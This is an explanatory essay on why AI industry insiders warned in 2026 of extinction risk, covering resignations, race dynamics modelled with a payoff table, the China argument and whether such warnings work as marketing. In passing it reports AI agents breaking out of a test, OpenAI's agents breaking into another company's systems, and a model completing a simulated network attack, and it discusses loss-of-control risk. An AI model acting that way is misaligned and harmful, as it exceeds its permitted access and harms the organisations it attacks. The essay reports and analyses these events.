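On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the statement in July, resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs most of its data. In his resignation post, reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was "not a marketing stunt", and that neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first.

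The post had more than 150 million views two days later, according to Fortune (2026). More senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, according to another Fortune article (2026). Gizmodo noted that Coxon agreed he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

His evidence is narrower than the reaction to it suggested. He told Axios, in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity* (2026), that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He describes what his colleagues believe and the pressure they feel, but he does not accuse Anthropic of any particular misconduct. He had been there for only four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so it is hard to accuse him of promoting Anthropic,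 although he still owns shares in OpenAI.

Unusually, people who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, a safety leader at the company, gave his estimate of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon's post. He added, in words that Axios published, that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to manage it. Anthropic intended to build such a system and was about to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that many people read his comments as either a public relations disaster or calculated fear marketing.

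Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen within a few years. He also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, it may be because senior people know more about unreleased models, because they joined when few people except the worried wanted to work on AI safety, or both. Senior names were also prominent on the July statement, but this is only weak support for his claim, because Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on recruiting them.

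Three days after Coxon resigned, Joe Benton, who had just left Anthropic's safety team to join the independent evaluator METR, published *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" by the risks of what they were building. He also vouched for the sincerity of Hubinger, his former manager, pointing out that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since before language models made money. That long record is better evidence of Hubinger's sincerity than a friend's testimony. The day after Benton's piece appeared, Amodei published his call to slow down.

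Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation the same week, with a seat on the committee that oversees safety. In a personal statement, he wrote that rapid acceleration could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if the company responded well, and he said his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

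### Robinson and Bengio

David Robinson led the writing of twelve safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches over three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he announced in *The Atlantic* that he had resigned, arguing that OpenAI moved from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves the safeguards. Robinson objected that this "guarantees periodic failures", whose scale grows as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted the kind of rigour that nuclear plants apply.

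OpenAI answered that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. This does not really address Robinson's objection, which was to the method of improving steadily after each failure.

Five days later Yoshua Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He asked those at frontier companies to leave, and suggested that they might join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. He wrote that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He said he was not judging those who stayed, and he accepted that they have information and resources that outsiders lack.

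Bengio also wrote that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He now calls this "motivated reasoning". People who suspect AI researchers of exaggerating the danger rarely consider that the researchers might have equally strong reasons to underestimate it.

### Do executives soften their fears in public?

Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. He named nobody and gave no examples. Some other testimony is consistent with his claim. Axios reporters had talked for months with dozens of people inside the companies and found them "increasingly spooked", and Benton's account of his colleagues is similar. But these reports are mostly about staff, while Coxon's claim is partly about executives.

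A better test is to compare what one person says in different settings, which is possible with Christiano. In the announcement published by the OpenAI Foundation, he said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". In the statement he published himself, he wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". The two statements are consistent, but someone who read only the first would be unlikely to guess the second. The July statement is also milder than its signatories' comments. People do seem to use milder language in official statements than under their own names, but all of these statements were public, so we can't tell from them what anyone says in private.

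The main problem with Coxon's claim is that executives have already said such alarming things publicly. Coxon himself told Axios that the industry's leaders are on record as expecting the potential for human extinction. Amodei may privately have a higher figure in mind than the 25% he has given publicly, or expect an earlier date, but he is hardly hiding his fear.

Leaders and employees differ more clearly in how confident they sound about the remedy. Amodei wrote in January that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence, Christiano says the industry is not on track, and Robinson says it is not nearly careful enough. These views are compatible with Amodei's, because his optimism depends on people making the right choices. But the staff are describing the choices companies are making now, and they sound much less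 confident.

At OpenAI some of the evidence points the other way. If Coxon is right that many people there have not absorbed the stakes, OpenAI's public warnings may be stronger than the typical employee's private opinion. The Decoder reported that insiders accused Altman in 2024 of acting in ways that contradicted his public statements on safety. Bengio makes a similar charge against the heads of the big companies in general. But people often fail to act on what frightens them, so their conduct is an imperfect guide to their beliefs. Private messages would be better evidence. If executives who warn of extinction in public were telling one another that the danger was remote, or good for business, Coxon's claim would be wrong about them.

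### What does the average employee think?

Signatures and resignations can't establish what employees as a whole think. If Trask's figures are right, at least 9.8% of Anthropic's staff supported the July statement, but the rest include people who disagreed, people who agreed and stayed quiet, and people who never saw it. Resignations are even less representative, because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated has no reason to leave a well-paid job and speak publicly about it.

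A company known for worrying about AI attracts worried applicants, so agreement among its staff may partly reflect who applied. Departures have the opposite effect. If safety researchers took Bengio's advice to leave, the remaining staff would be less worried on average, even if nobody had changed their mind.

Employees who own shares have conflicting incentives. If the marketing explanation is right, they gain from making the technology sound powerful. But they lose money if frightened governments restrict it, and those waiting for shares to vest have good reason not to annoy the company. Coxon and Kokotajlo are more credible because they gave up something valuable, but that also makes them unlikely to be typical.

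Some employees are probably afraid to speak. Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, 267 signed anonymously, although the statement was mild and senior executives' names were at the top. They may have feared strangers online as much as their employers. Shortly before Robinson left, the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and his resignation. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may have made colleagues more careful about talking to outsiders.

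A survey avoids some of these problems because the researchers choose whom to ask. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted replied, or 2,778 people. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Other respondents got a version that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. Disaster from one cause cannot be likelier than disaster from any cause, so the answers evidently depended a good deal on the wording.

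The survey covered the research field as a whole, not the staff of frontier companies, and it predates most of the events that alarmed people in 2026. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, while most respondents were given no time limit, so his is more pessimistic than a direct comparison suggests. But a risk of at least 10% was already a common estimate among AI researchers, including many who had no company to promote.

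## Why do people who fear the technology go on building it?

Many safety researchers at AI companies feel trapped, according to Benton. They believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may contribute to enormous harm if they continue. The heads of the companies describe much the same dilemma, and nearly all have decided to continue. Nate Soares, who regards their reasoning as an excuse, summarizes it in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) as the claim that they can't stop the race to build advanced AI, but can take part more safely than their competitors.

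### The argument for building

Amodei has explained the reasoning at greater length than any other company leader. Put together from several of his essays, it goes roughly like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not any particular company does.
2. The danger depends on how developers build it, so a careful developer at the front is better than a careless one.
3. Safety research needs the most capable models.
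4. A leading company can influence the law and its competitors' habits.
5. The benefits are very large, so refusing to build the technology also has a cost.

Therefore, people who fear AI should help to build it, at or near the front.

Amodei believes someone will build powerful AI because the method is so simple. In January he wrote that it was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, and that if one company held back, others would build it "nearly as fast". The evidence for the second claim is good. In a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he writes that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One company's withdrawal would therefore cause little delay.

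The argument is weaker on the political question of whether anyone could stop all the companies. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. Amodei is also less cautious on this question than when he discusses extinction. He criticises pessimists for treating an argument about incentives as proof that AI will seek power. Yet in the same essay he argues that nobody can substantially slow AI down because of the incentives companies and states face, though by September he was asking them to do so.

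Amodei's case for a careful developer rests on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market pressure makes others copy it. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. To create this pressure, he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few of these messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique of the company, CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. But Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The net effect depends on whether the extra caution outweighs the extra speed, and nobody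 has measured either.

The claim that safety research needs the best models is stronger than it was in 2023. Amodei calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to the best models, but they don't necessarily have to work for the company that trains them, because outside evaluators can study a model if the company gives them access.

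Amodei can cite the state transparency laws that Anthropic helped pass as evidence of the company's influence. CA23 also states that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a personal reason to worry about delay. People will die waiting for treatments. Those deaths are a reason to build AI soon, but not for any particular company to build it first, and they have to be weighed against the risk AI poses to everyone who would benefit from it.

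### How the companies began

DeepMind, now owned by Google, began in London in 2010. In 2011 its co-founder Shane Legg told an interviewer that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. Fear and ambition were both present from the start, but we can't tell from this whether the fear was a reason for founding the company.

The connection is clearer at OpenAI. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In an email to Musk that year, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two co-founded OpenAI that December.

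Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. He writes that they believed a company that built AI carefully could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that Soares leads, had been warning about superintelligence for years before OpenAI was founded. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online material for their book on the danger, he and Soares recall telling Altman and Musk that starting OpenAI seemed foolish and likely to make things more dangerous. Before Amodei joined OpenAI, they also advised him against his push to make models ever larger. They were right that new companies would intensify the race. OpenAI was supposed to be a safer alternative to Google, and Anthropic a more careful company than its rivals, but each also added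 a competitor. It is harder to say whether the world is more dangerous as a result, because Google would have gone on developing AI without them.

### A race between two companies

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A small model with invented numbers shows when the description fits.

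Two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. Winning is worth 100, and a catastrophe costs each company an amount C. Racing improves a company's chance of winning but also makes a catastrophe more likely. If p is the probability of catastrophe, a company's expected payoff is:

(1 − p) × chance of the prize × 100 − p × C

If both companies slow down, for example, each has a 50% chance of the prize and p is 5%. With C at 100, the payoff is 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 100, or 42.5. The table gives one company's payoffs.

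| What the companies do | Its chance of the prize | Probability of catastrophe | Payoff if C = 100 | Payoff if C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 50% | 5% | 42.5 | −2.5 |
| It races and its rival slows | 90% | 15% | 61.5 | −73.5 |
| It slows and its rival races | 10% | 15% | −6.5 | −141.5 |
| Both race | 50% | 25% | 12.5 | −212.5 |

When C is 100, the company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, racing raises the company's payoff from 42.5 to 61.5. If the rival races, racing raises the company's payoff from −6.5 to 12.5. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 12.5 each, although they would get 42.5 each if both slowed down.

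When C is 1,000, the company should slow down whatever its rival does. If the rival races, slowing down gives −141.5 and racing gives −212.5. Racing always adds 29 to a company's expected winnings and 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, so slowing down becomes the better choice once a tenth of C is more than 29, which means once C is above 290.

A company that cares only about money can't lose much more than its own value, so its C is probably low. Someone who counts everyone's death as part of the loss should put C far above 290. The excuse that "everyone else is racing" therefore works best for people who aren't very afraid of extinction. Those who are very afraid need the further reason that a rival's victory would be more dangerous than their own.

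Suppose the rival is so careless that p, the probability of catastrophe, is 40% if it races alone, but only 25% if a careful company races too and sometimes wins. Joining the race then lowers p, so it is the better choice however large C is. This is the "better us than them" argument, which holds only if the careful company reduces the total risk. A company that replaces an equally dangerous one may make money, but it doesn't reduce that risk.

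The model also explains how executives can sincerely ask for rules while they race. When C is 100, an authority that forced both companies to slow down would leave each of them 30 better off. David Krueger, an AI researcher who has worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, described executives in roughly these terms when he testified to Canada's Parliament. In the transcript on openparliament.ca, he says they are desperate because they are a few years from building something that scares them, and that they want something to step in and defuse the race but generally don't believe this is possible. Krueger thinks they are wrong, because governments could control the supply of advanced chips and the energy for data centres. He also sees motives besides fear of competitors. He thinks some executives want to make "tons of money", and that some people in the industry would actually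 like AI to replace humanity.

### The China argument

Amodei's other reason for continuing is that he fears an authoritarian government, above all China's, will develop powerful AI first and use it to dominate everyone else. In January he saw no way to persuade such governments to stop.

The race model can include this fear. Suppose a rival's victory is terrible even without a catastrophe, because the rival is a dictatorship. With the numbers in the table, racing makes that outcome 39 percentage points less likely. If C is 1,000, racing becomes the better choice again once the harm from the rival's victory exceeds about 182, or 18% of the harm from the catastrophe. As C rises, that share approaches 26%. Someone who thinks a permanent world dictatorship would be a third as bad as extinction could therefore fear extinction intensely and still have a reason to race. The exact percentages mean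 little, but the argument depends on how bad the two disasters are relative to each other, as well as on how likely each is.

Bengio rejects the argument because he thinks neither country is ready to build such AI safely. If either country would lose control of its own superintelligence, it hardly matters which one builds it first.

Even if the China argument is right, it supports only keeping democracies ahead of China, and does not obviously give Anthropic a reason to race against OpenAI. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The American companies could together use some of that lead to work on safety and still stay ahead. Racing may not increase the lead anyway. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, argues that Anthropic has sped up Chinese development through distillation, which means training one model on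 a stronger model's outputs.

It is harder to say how much time safety research needs. In September Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the research to take many years. He points out that the American lead is much shorter than that, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland accepts that losing to China would be dangerous, but unlike Amodei, he wants to find out whether China would agree to a deal before concluding that it won't.

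### Does the argument justify itself?

If every company races because it expects the others to, that expectation keeps the race going. Bengio compares this race with the one in 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in 2024, led a research infrastructure team and resigned in 2026, thinks the company has pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement.

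Defenders can reply that the expectation is correct. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its competitors would still have their models, chips and customers. This is a strong reply to the demand that Anthropic close, but it doesn't address the complaint that the company's earlier choices helped create the pressure it now cites.

Every competitor can also use the same argument. Bengio observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. These claims can't all be true, so a company's confidence in its own carefulness is poor evidence that it is careful. One of the claims may still be true. CA23, who thinks Anthropic's strategy is deeply flawed, still considers its models obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary use. But even a real difference of this kind might not be large enough to justify making everyone go faster.

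The argument also encourages motivated reasoning. Zarkesh explains that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust others to lead. Its own speed is harder to defend if it thinks well of its competitors, so it has an incentive to think badly of them, and of Altman in particular. People who took the job to do good also have a personal reason to believe the argument, because they find it very painful to consider that they may be doing harm. Zarkesh says that Anthropic at first wasn't sure it should make models more capable at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

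This kind of reasoning doesn't require a financial motive. Bengio has admitted to reasoning the same way about his life's work, and he stopped only when he saw from ChatGPT how far the technology had come.

Having a motive to believe something does not make it false, and former employees have motives too. It is more comfortable for Zarkesh to think that leaving was right. But Zarkesh also calls Anthropic's founding premise sincere and gives the company a lot of credit for its safety work, which makes the criticism more believable than it would be from a competitor.

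Distrust could also make it harder to agree to slow down. Any agreement will involve judgement calls, and a company that assumes bad faith will always find a reasonable objection to the terms. In November OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text, a measure of progress that companies usually guard closely. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but accepts that OpenAI may prefer a measure that suits its own position.

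### Should they leave, or stop?

Bengio urges researchers to leave partly because he hopes they will do better work elsewhere. Another reason to leave is that a resignation can be a stronger warning than anything an employee says from inside. Umoh relates the choice to the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit", leaving an institution, and "voice", trying to change it from within. People who leave can speak freely but lose the access and influence they had inside. But the longer people work on something before they call it dangerous, the harder it is to tell whether they are acting on principle or trying to clear their name.

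Employees who stay can argue that the company would replace them with someone less worried. That is more convincing for a safety researcher, whose successor may care less about safety, than for an engineer who makes models more capable. If the engineer's successor is less skilled, the resignation slows the company slightly. In remarks to *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and simply tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. Soares isn't sure whether building the technology is ever right in these circumstances, but he argues that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence has a greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

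Scott Alexander, who defended the sincerity of AI leaders, opposes the idea that careful companies must stop on their own and their worried employees must quit. In *Against SURA* (2026), he says a global pause gives the best chance of survival, but he wants a backup plan in case nobody can get one. In that plan, the careful companies stay ahead and then pause together for as long as their lead over the nearest careless competitor allows. They "burn the lead" by using that time for alignment research, with help from AI systems on the brink of superintelligence, and release their own systems at the last possible moment. Companies that had already stopped would have no lead to use this way. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but can't think of a much better one for a world that fails to stop the race.

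The companies may not have much of a lead to use for a pause. CA23 estimates that Anthropic would end up with a lead of less than a month. A joint pause by all the American companies could last longer, because their lead over China is longer than their leads over one another, but it would require cooperation, which the race discourages.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander is attacking a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and invite others to do the same. If they don't, it resumes. In the race model, this might be worth trying even when C is only 100. If both companies are racing and one slows down for good, it gains 30 if its rival follows and loses 19 if the rival doesn't, so it gains on average if the rival has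 more than about a 39% chance of following. A company that could end its pause would lose less if the rival didn't follow, so the pause would be worth trying at lower odds.

Irving adds that a conditional pause is not necessarily easier to get than a simple one. The company would have to decide whether its rivals were really slowing down, and he doubts that companies tend to act on such ambiguous evidence.

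## Does warning of danger help a company's business?

Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone when his employer was about to sell shares to the public. Two days later, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported Wall Street's reaction. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said investors didn't care. Mandeep Singh, who heads technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the publicity might even help, because a company courting investors wants attention.

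The marketing explanation generalises from remarks like Singh's. Its supporters believe that warnings bring AI companies money, customers and staff.

### How a warning could sell AI

The argument that warnings help a company's business rests on the assumption that only a powerful product can be very dangerous. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can handle a few work emails. Investors who hear the warning learn that the technology may be important enough to justify its enormous cost. Researchers who worry about AI learn which company shares their concern. Journalists also cover the warning, which gives the company free publicity.

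According to Singh, if AI models are powerful enough to threaten companies and governments, those customers will have to buy AI to defend themselves, so spending that used to be optional becomes compulsory.

A reputation for safety may also help a company win customers from its competitors, even when it warns about the whole industry. If every supplier's model is risky, a cautious buyer will prefer the supplier that seems to take the most care. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*, published in March 2026, says that portraying AI as dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. That idea is also central to the capture explanation. Axios calls it an effective message for raising money and notes that Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before.

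The first step holds only for some dangers. A model that can find security flaws for an attacker can also find them for a defender, so a warning about misuse is also a claim about the model's quality. But a business that hears about agents breaking out of a test has a reason to see a defect in the product and keep the agents away from its accounts and customer records.

Editors at the technology site TechCrunch disagreed about whether stories of dangerous models work as publicity, according to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese report of their discussion. Kirsten Korosec thought that stories of models escaping their restrictions could unintentionally show off a company's ability, and that investors might even pay more for a company whose models seemed dangerous. Sean O'Kane thought incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face looked more like signs that companies had not fully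 mastered their own models than like polished publicity.

### "Criti-hype" and its descendants

Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Critics of technology make this mistake when they take a company's boasts at face value and then denounce the terrible consequences, because doing so helps spread the boasts.

A few weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023, an editorial in the journal *Nature* made a similar complaint about the companies' own warnings. It argued that the picture of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulating them. This argument is hard to reconcile with the capture explanation, in which the companies warn of danger because they want regulation.

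Hubinger's post revived the argument in September 2026. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the post had spread through Silicon Valley, Wall Street and Washington and might complicate the share sale. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by the writer Richard Seymour, applied Vinsel's term to Hubinger and Coxon. Seymour argues that such warnings confuse two senses of "goal". Researchers can usefully describe a model as if it had goals, because doing so helps them predict its behaviour, but he thinks those who warn of extinction then treat these goals as real causes that could generate further goals, such as survival and power. On this view, the warning makes the product seem more impressive by crediting it with a will of its own.

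That argument is about whether the warning is true, and it may not be needed to answer the practical question. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems whether or not they "really" wanted to. Seymour also says he doesn't doubt the good faith of people like Coxon and Hubinger, and Serazio calls doomsday talk part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". Evidence that the speakers are sincere therefore doesn't count against these critics' claim, which is about the effect of warnings. The claim needs evidence that warnings help the companies that give them.

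Serazio's own research offers a little evidence against it. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Companies have paid for commercials showing people using AI to organise a book club or help with a eulogy. When companies choose their own message for consumers, they evidently prefer to make the technology look ordinary and helpful.

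### GPT-2

The first well-known dispute of this kind began in February 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI released a version about a twelfth of that size but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

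Headlines soon described an AI "too dangerous to release". Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Some journalists had tried the full model before most researchers could examine it, which added to the annoyance.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. In August, two master's students at Brown University also published their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Withholding the full model could therefore have delayed a determined group by only a few months. OpenAI released it in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its research partners had found that people considered GPT-2's text fairly convincing and that extremists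 could adapt the model to produce propaganda. The dangers were plausible, and people later misused much better models in these ways, but GPT-2 itself seems to have done little harm.

The timing fits the marketing explanation. OpenAI had no product to sell in February 2019, but it set up a profit-making arm within a month of announcing GPT-2, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Nobody has shown that the warning contributed to either. Investors could see that GPT-2 wrote better than earlier models, and they might have been just as impressed if OpenAI had published everything at once. The warning did bring OpenAI more press coverage, as well as a reputation for exaggeration that critics still bring up.

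### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a similar decision in April 2026, with much more at stake, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to large companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic said the model could find unknown security flaws and write working attacks on them, so defenders needed time to fix the flaws first. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

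Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter. The comparison is partly fair. Anthropic gave the participants up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay, and many were the sort of customer an AI company wants. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to discuss the risks. Singh's argument about compulsory spending fits this situation well.

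But the evidence for the danger was far better than it had been for GPT-2. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, though no one was actively defending the network. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single version of its Firefox browser.

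Some security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated how far ahead the model was. The security company AISLE gave several small, cheap models the relevant pieces of code and reported that they could recognise some of the same flaws. This is easier than searching a whole program for flaws and then building an attack, so the result doesn't show that the small models were equally dangerous. But it suggests that holding back one model would give defenders only limited extra time.

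OpenAI also restricted its most capable cybersecurity models to vetted users that spring, so it is hard to dismiss the practice as a sales technique peculiar to Anthropic. A company that restricts a release also gives up sales to everyone else. Some observers suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos widely anyway. If they were right, it gave up fewer sales than it appeared to.

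In both cases, a company said its model was too dangerous to release freely, got a great deal of attention and annoyed its rivals or peers. The cases differ in how well outside testing supported the claim of danger, which people could not have learned by studying the companies' motives.

### What warnings cost

Communications advisers are divided about AI executives' warnings of danger. Axios quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive who co-hosts a podcast on corporate communication, from a call organised by Mixing Board. He said the warnings were partly fundraising and partly a way for the companies to justify their existence, with some audience engagement and probably a little ego as well. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, said some executives describe themselves as simply worried. He also thought their "intellectual honesty" might partly make up for weak regulation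 without slowing the companies' growth.

Both may be right about some executives, but much of the talk that Axios collected was about jobs and social disruption. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate large numbers of office jobs, and Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, had predicted that it would reduce the political power of highly educated voters. Warning people that they may lose their livelihoods to a product could impress employers who want to cut costs, but it is a poor way to win over employees. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election, so if they were using fear as marketing, some of them had begun to regret it.

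Opposition to data centres is a more immediate problem for companies that need enormous computing power. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local campaigns, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Most residents complained about electricity bills, water, noise and land rather than extinction, and the campaigns began well before the warnings of 2026. Warnings may still help opponents find allies. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, partly to give democracy time to catch up with the technology.

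Warnings can also annoy a government. In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, complained that the companies were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected Coxon and Hubinger's warning when they spoke out in September. President Trump called the idea of a robot takeover a hoax and wrote of "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about the terms of a contract, so it is evidence that acting on safety concerns, rather than talking about them, can hurt a company's business.

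Some investors also worry about the political response. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some thought doom talk could lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would dilute everyone else's shares. Others expect strict regulation.

There is less sign that warnings have frightened business customers away. The number of large customers Anthropic has multiplied in the year it warned most loudly. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, is more concerned about an ordinary failure, like the faulty software update that led the security company CrowdStrike to lose a good part of its market value. The Hugging Face incident raises that worry directly, unlike a warning about extinction.

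A company that advertises its caution also gives critics a standard to hold it to. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology figures published the "MisAnthropic Statement". It accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI might escape human control while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the signatories also included Nobel and Turing prize winners and "Beff Jezos", a well-known pseudonymous campaigner for faster AI development. The statement united people who otherwise disagree about whether to slow AI down.

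### What happened to share prices

Share prices are a more direct test of what investors thought, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded in September. The nearest evidence is the share prices of their suppliers, competitors and investors. Amodei published his call to slow down on Saturday 12 September, and markets reopened on Monday 14 September.

| Company | Connection with AI | Change on 14 September | Period |
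|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −13% | Day |
| ASML | Makes chip-making equipment | −6% | Day |
| Micron and Sandisk | Make memory and storage | About −5% | Day |
| AMD | Designs AI chips | −4% | Day |
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | −3.3% | Day |
| Amazon | Builds data centres | About −1.6% | Morning |
| Meta | Builds data centres and trains models | About +1.4% | Morning |
| Microsoft | Builds data centres | +1.6% | Morning |
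| Alphabet | Builds data centres and owns Google DeepMind | Almost +2% | Morning |

The full-day figures come from The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026), and the morning figures from Roytburg's *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026). The Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell only about 0.5%, or 147 points according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026).

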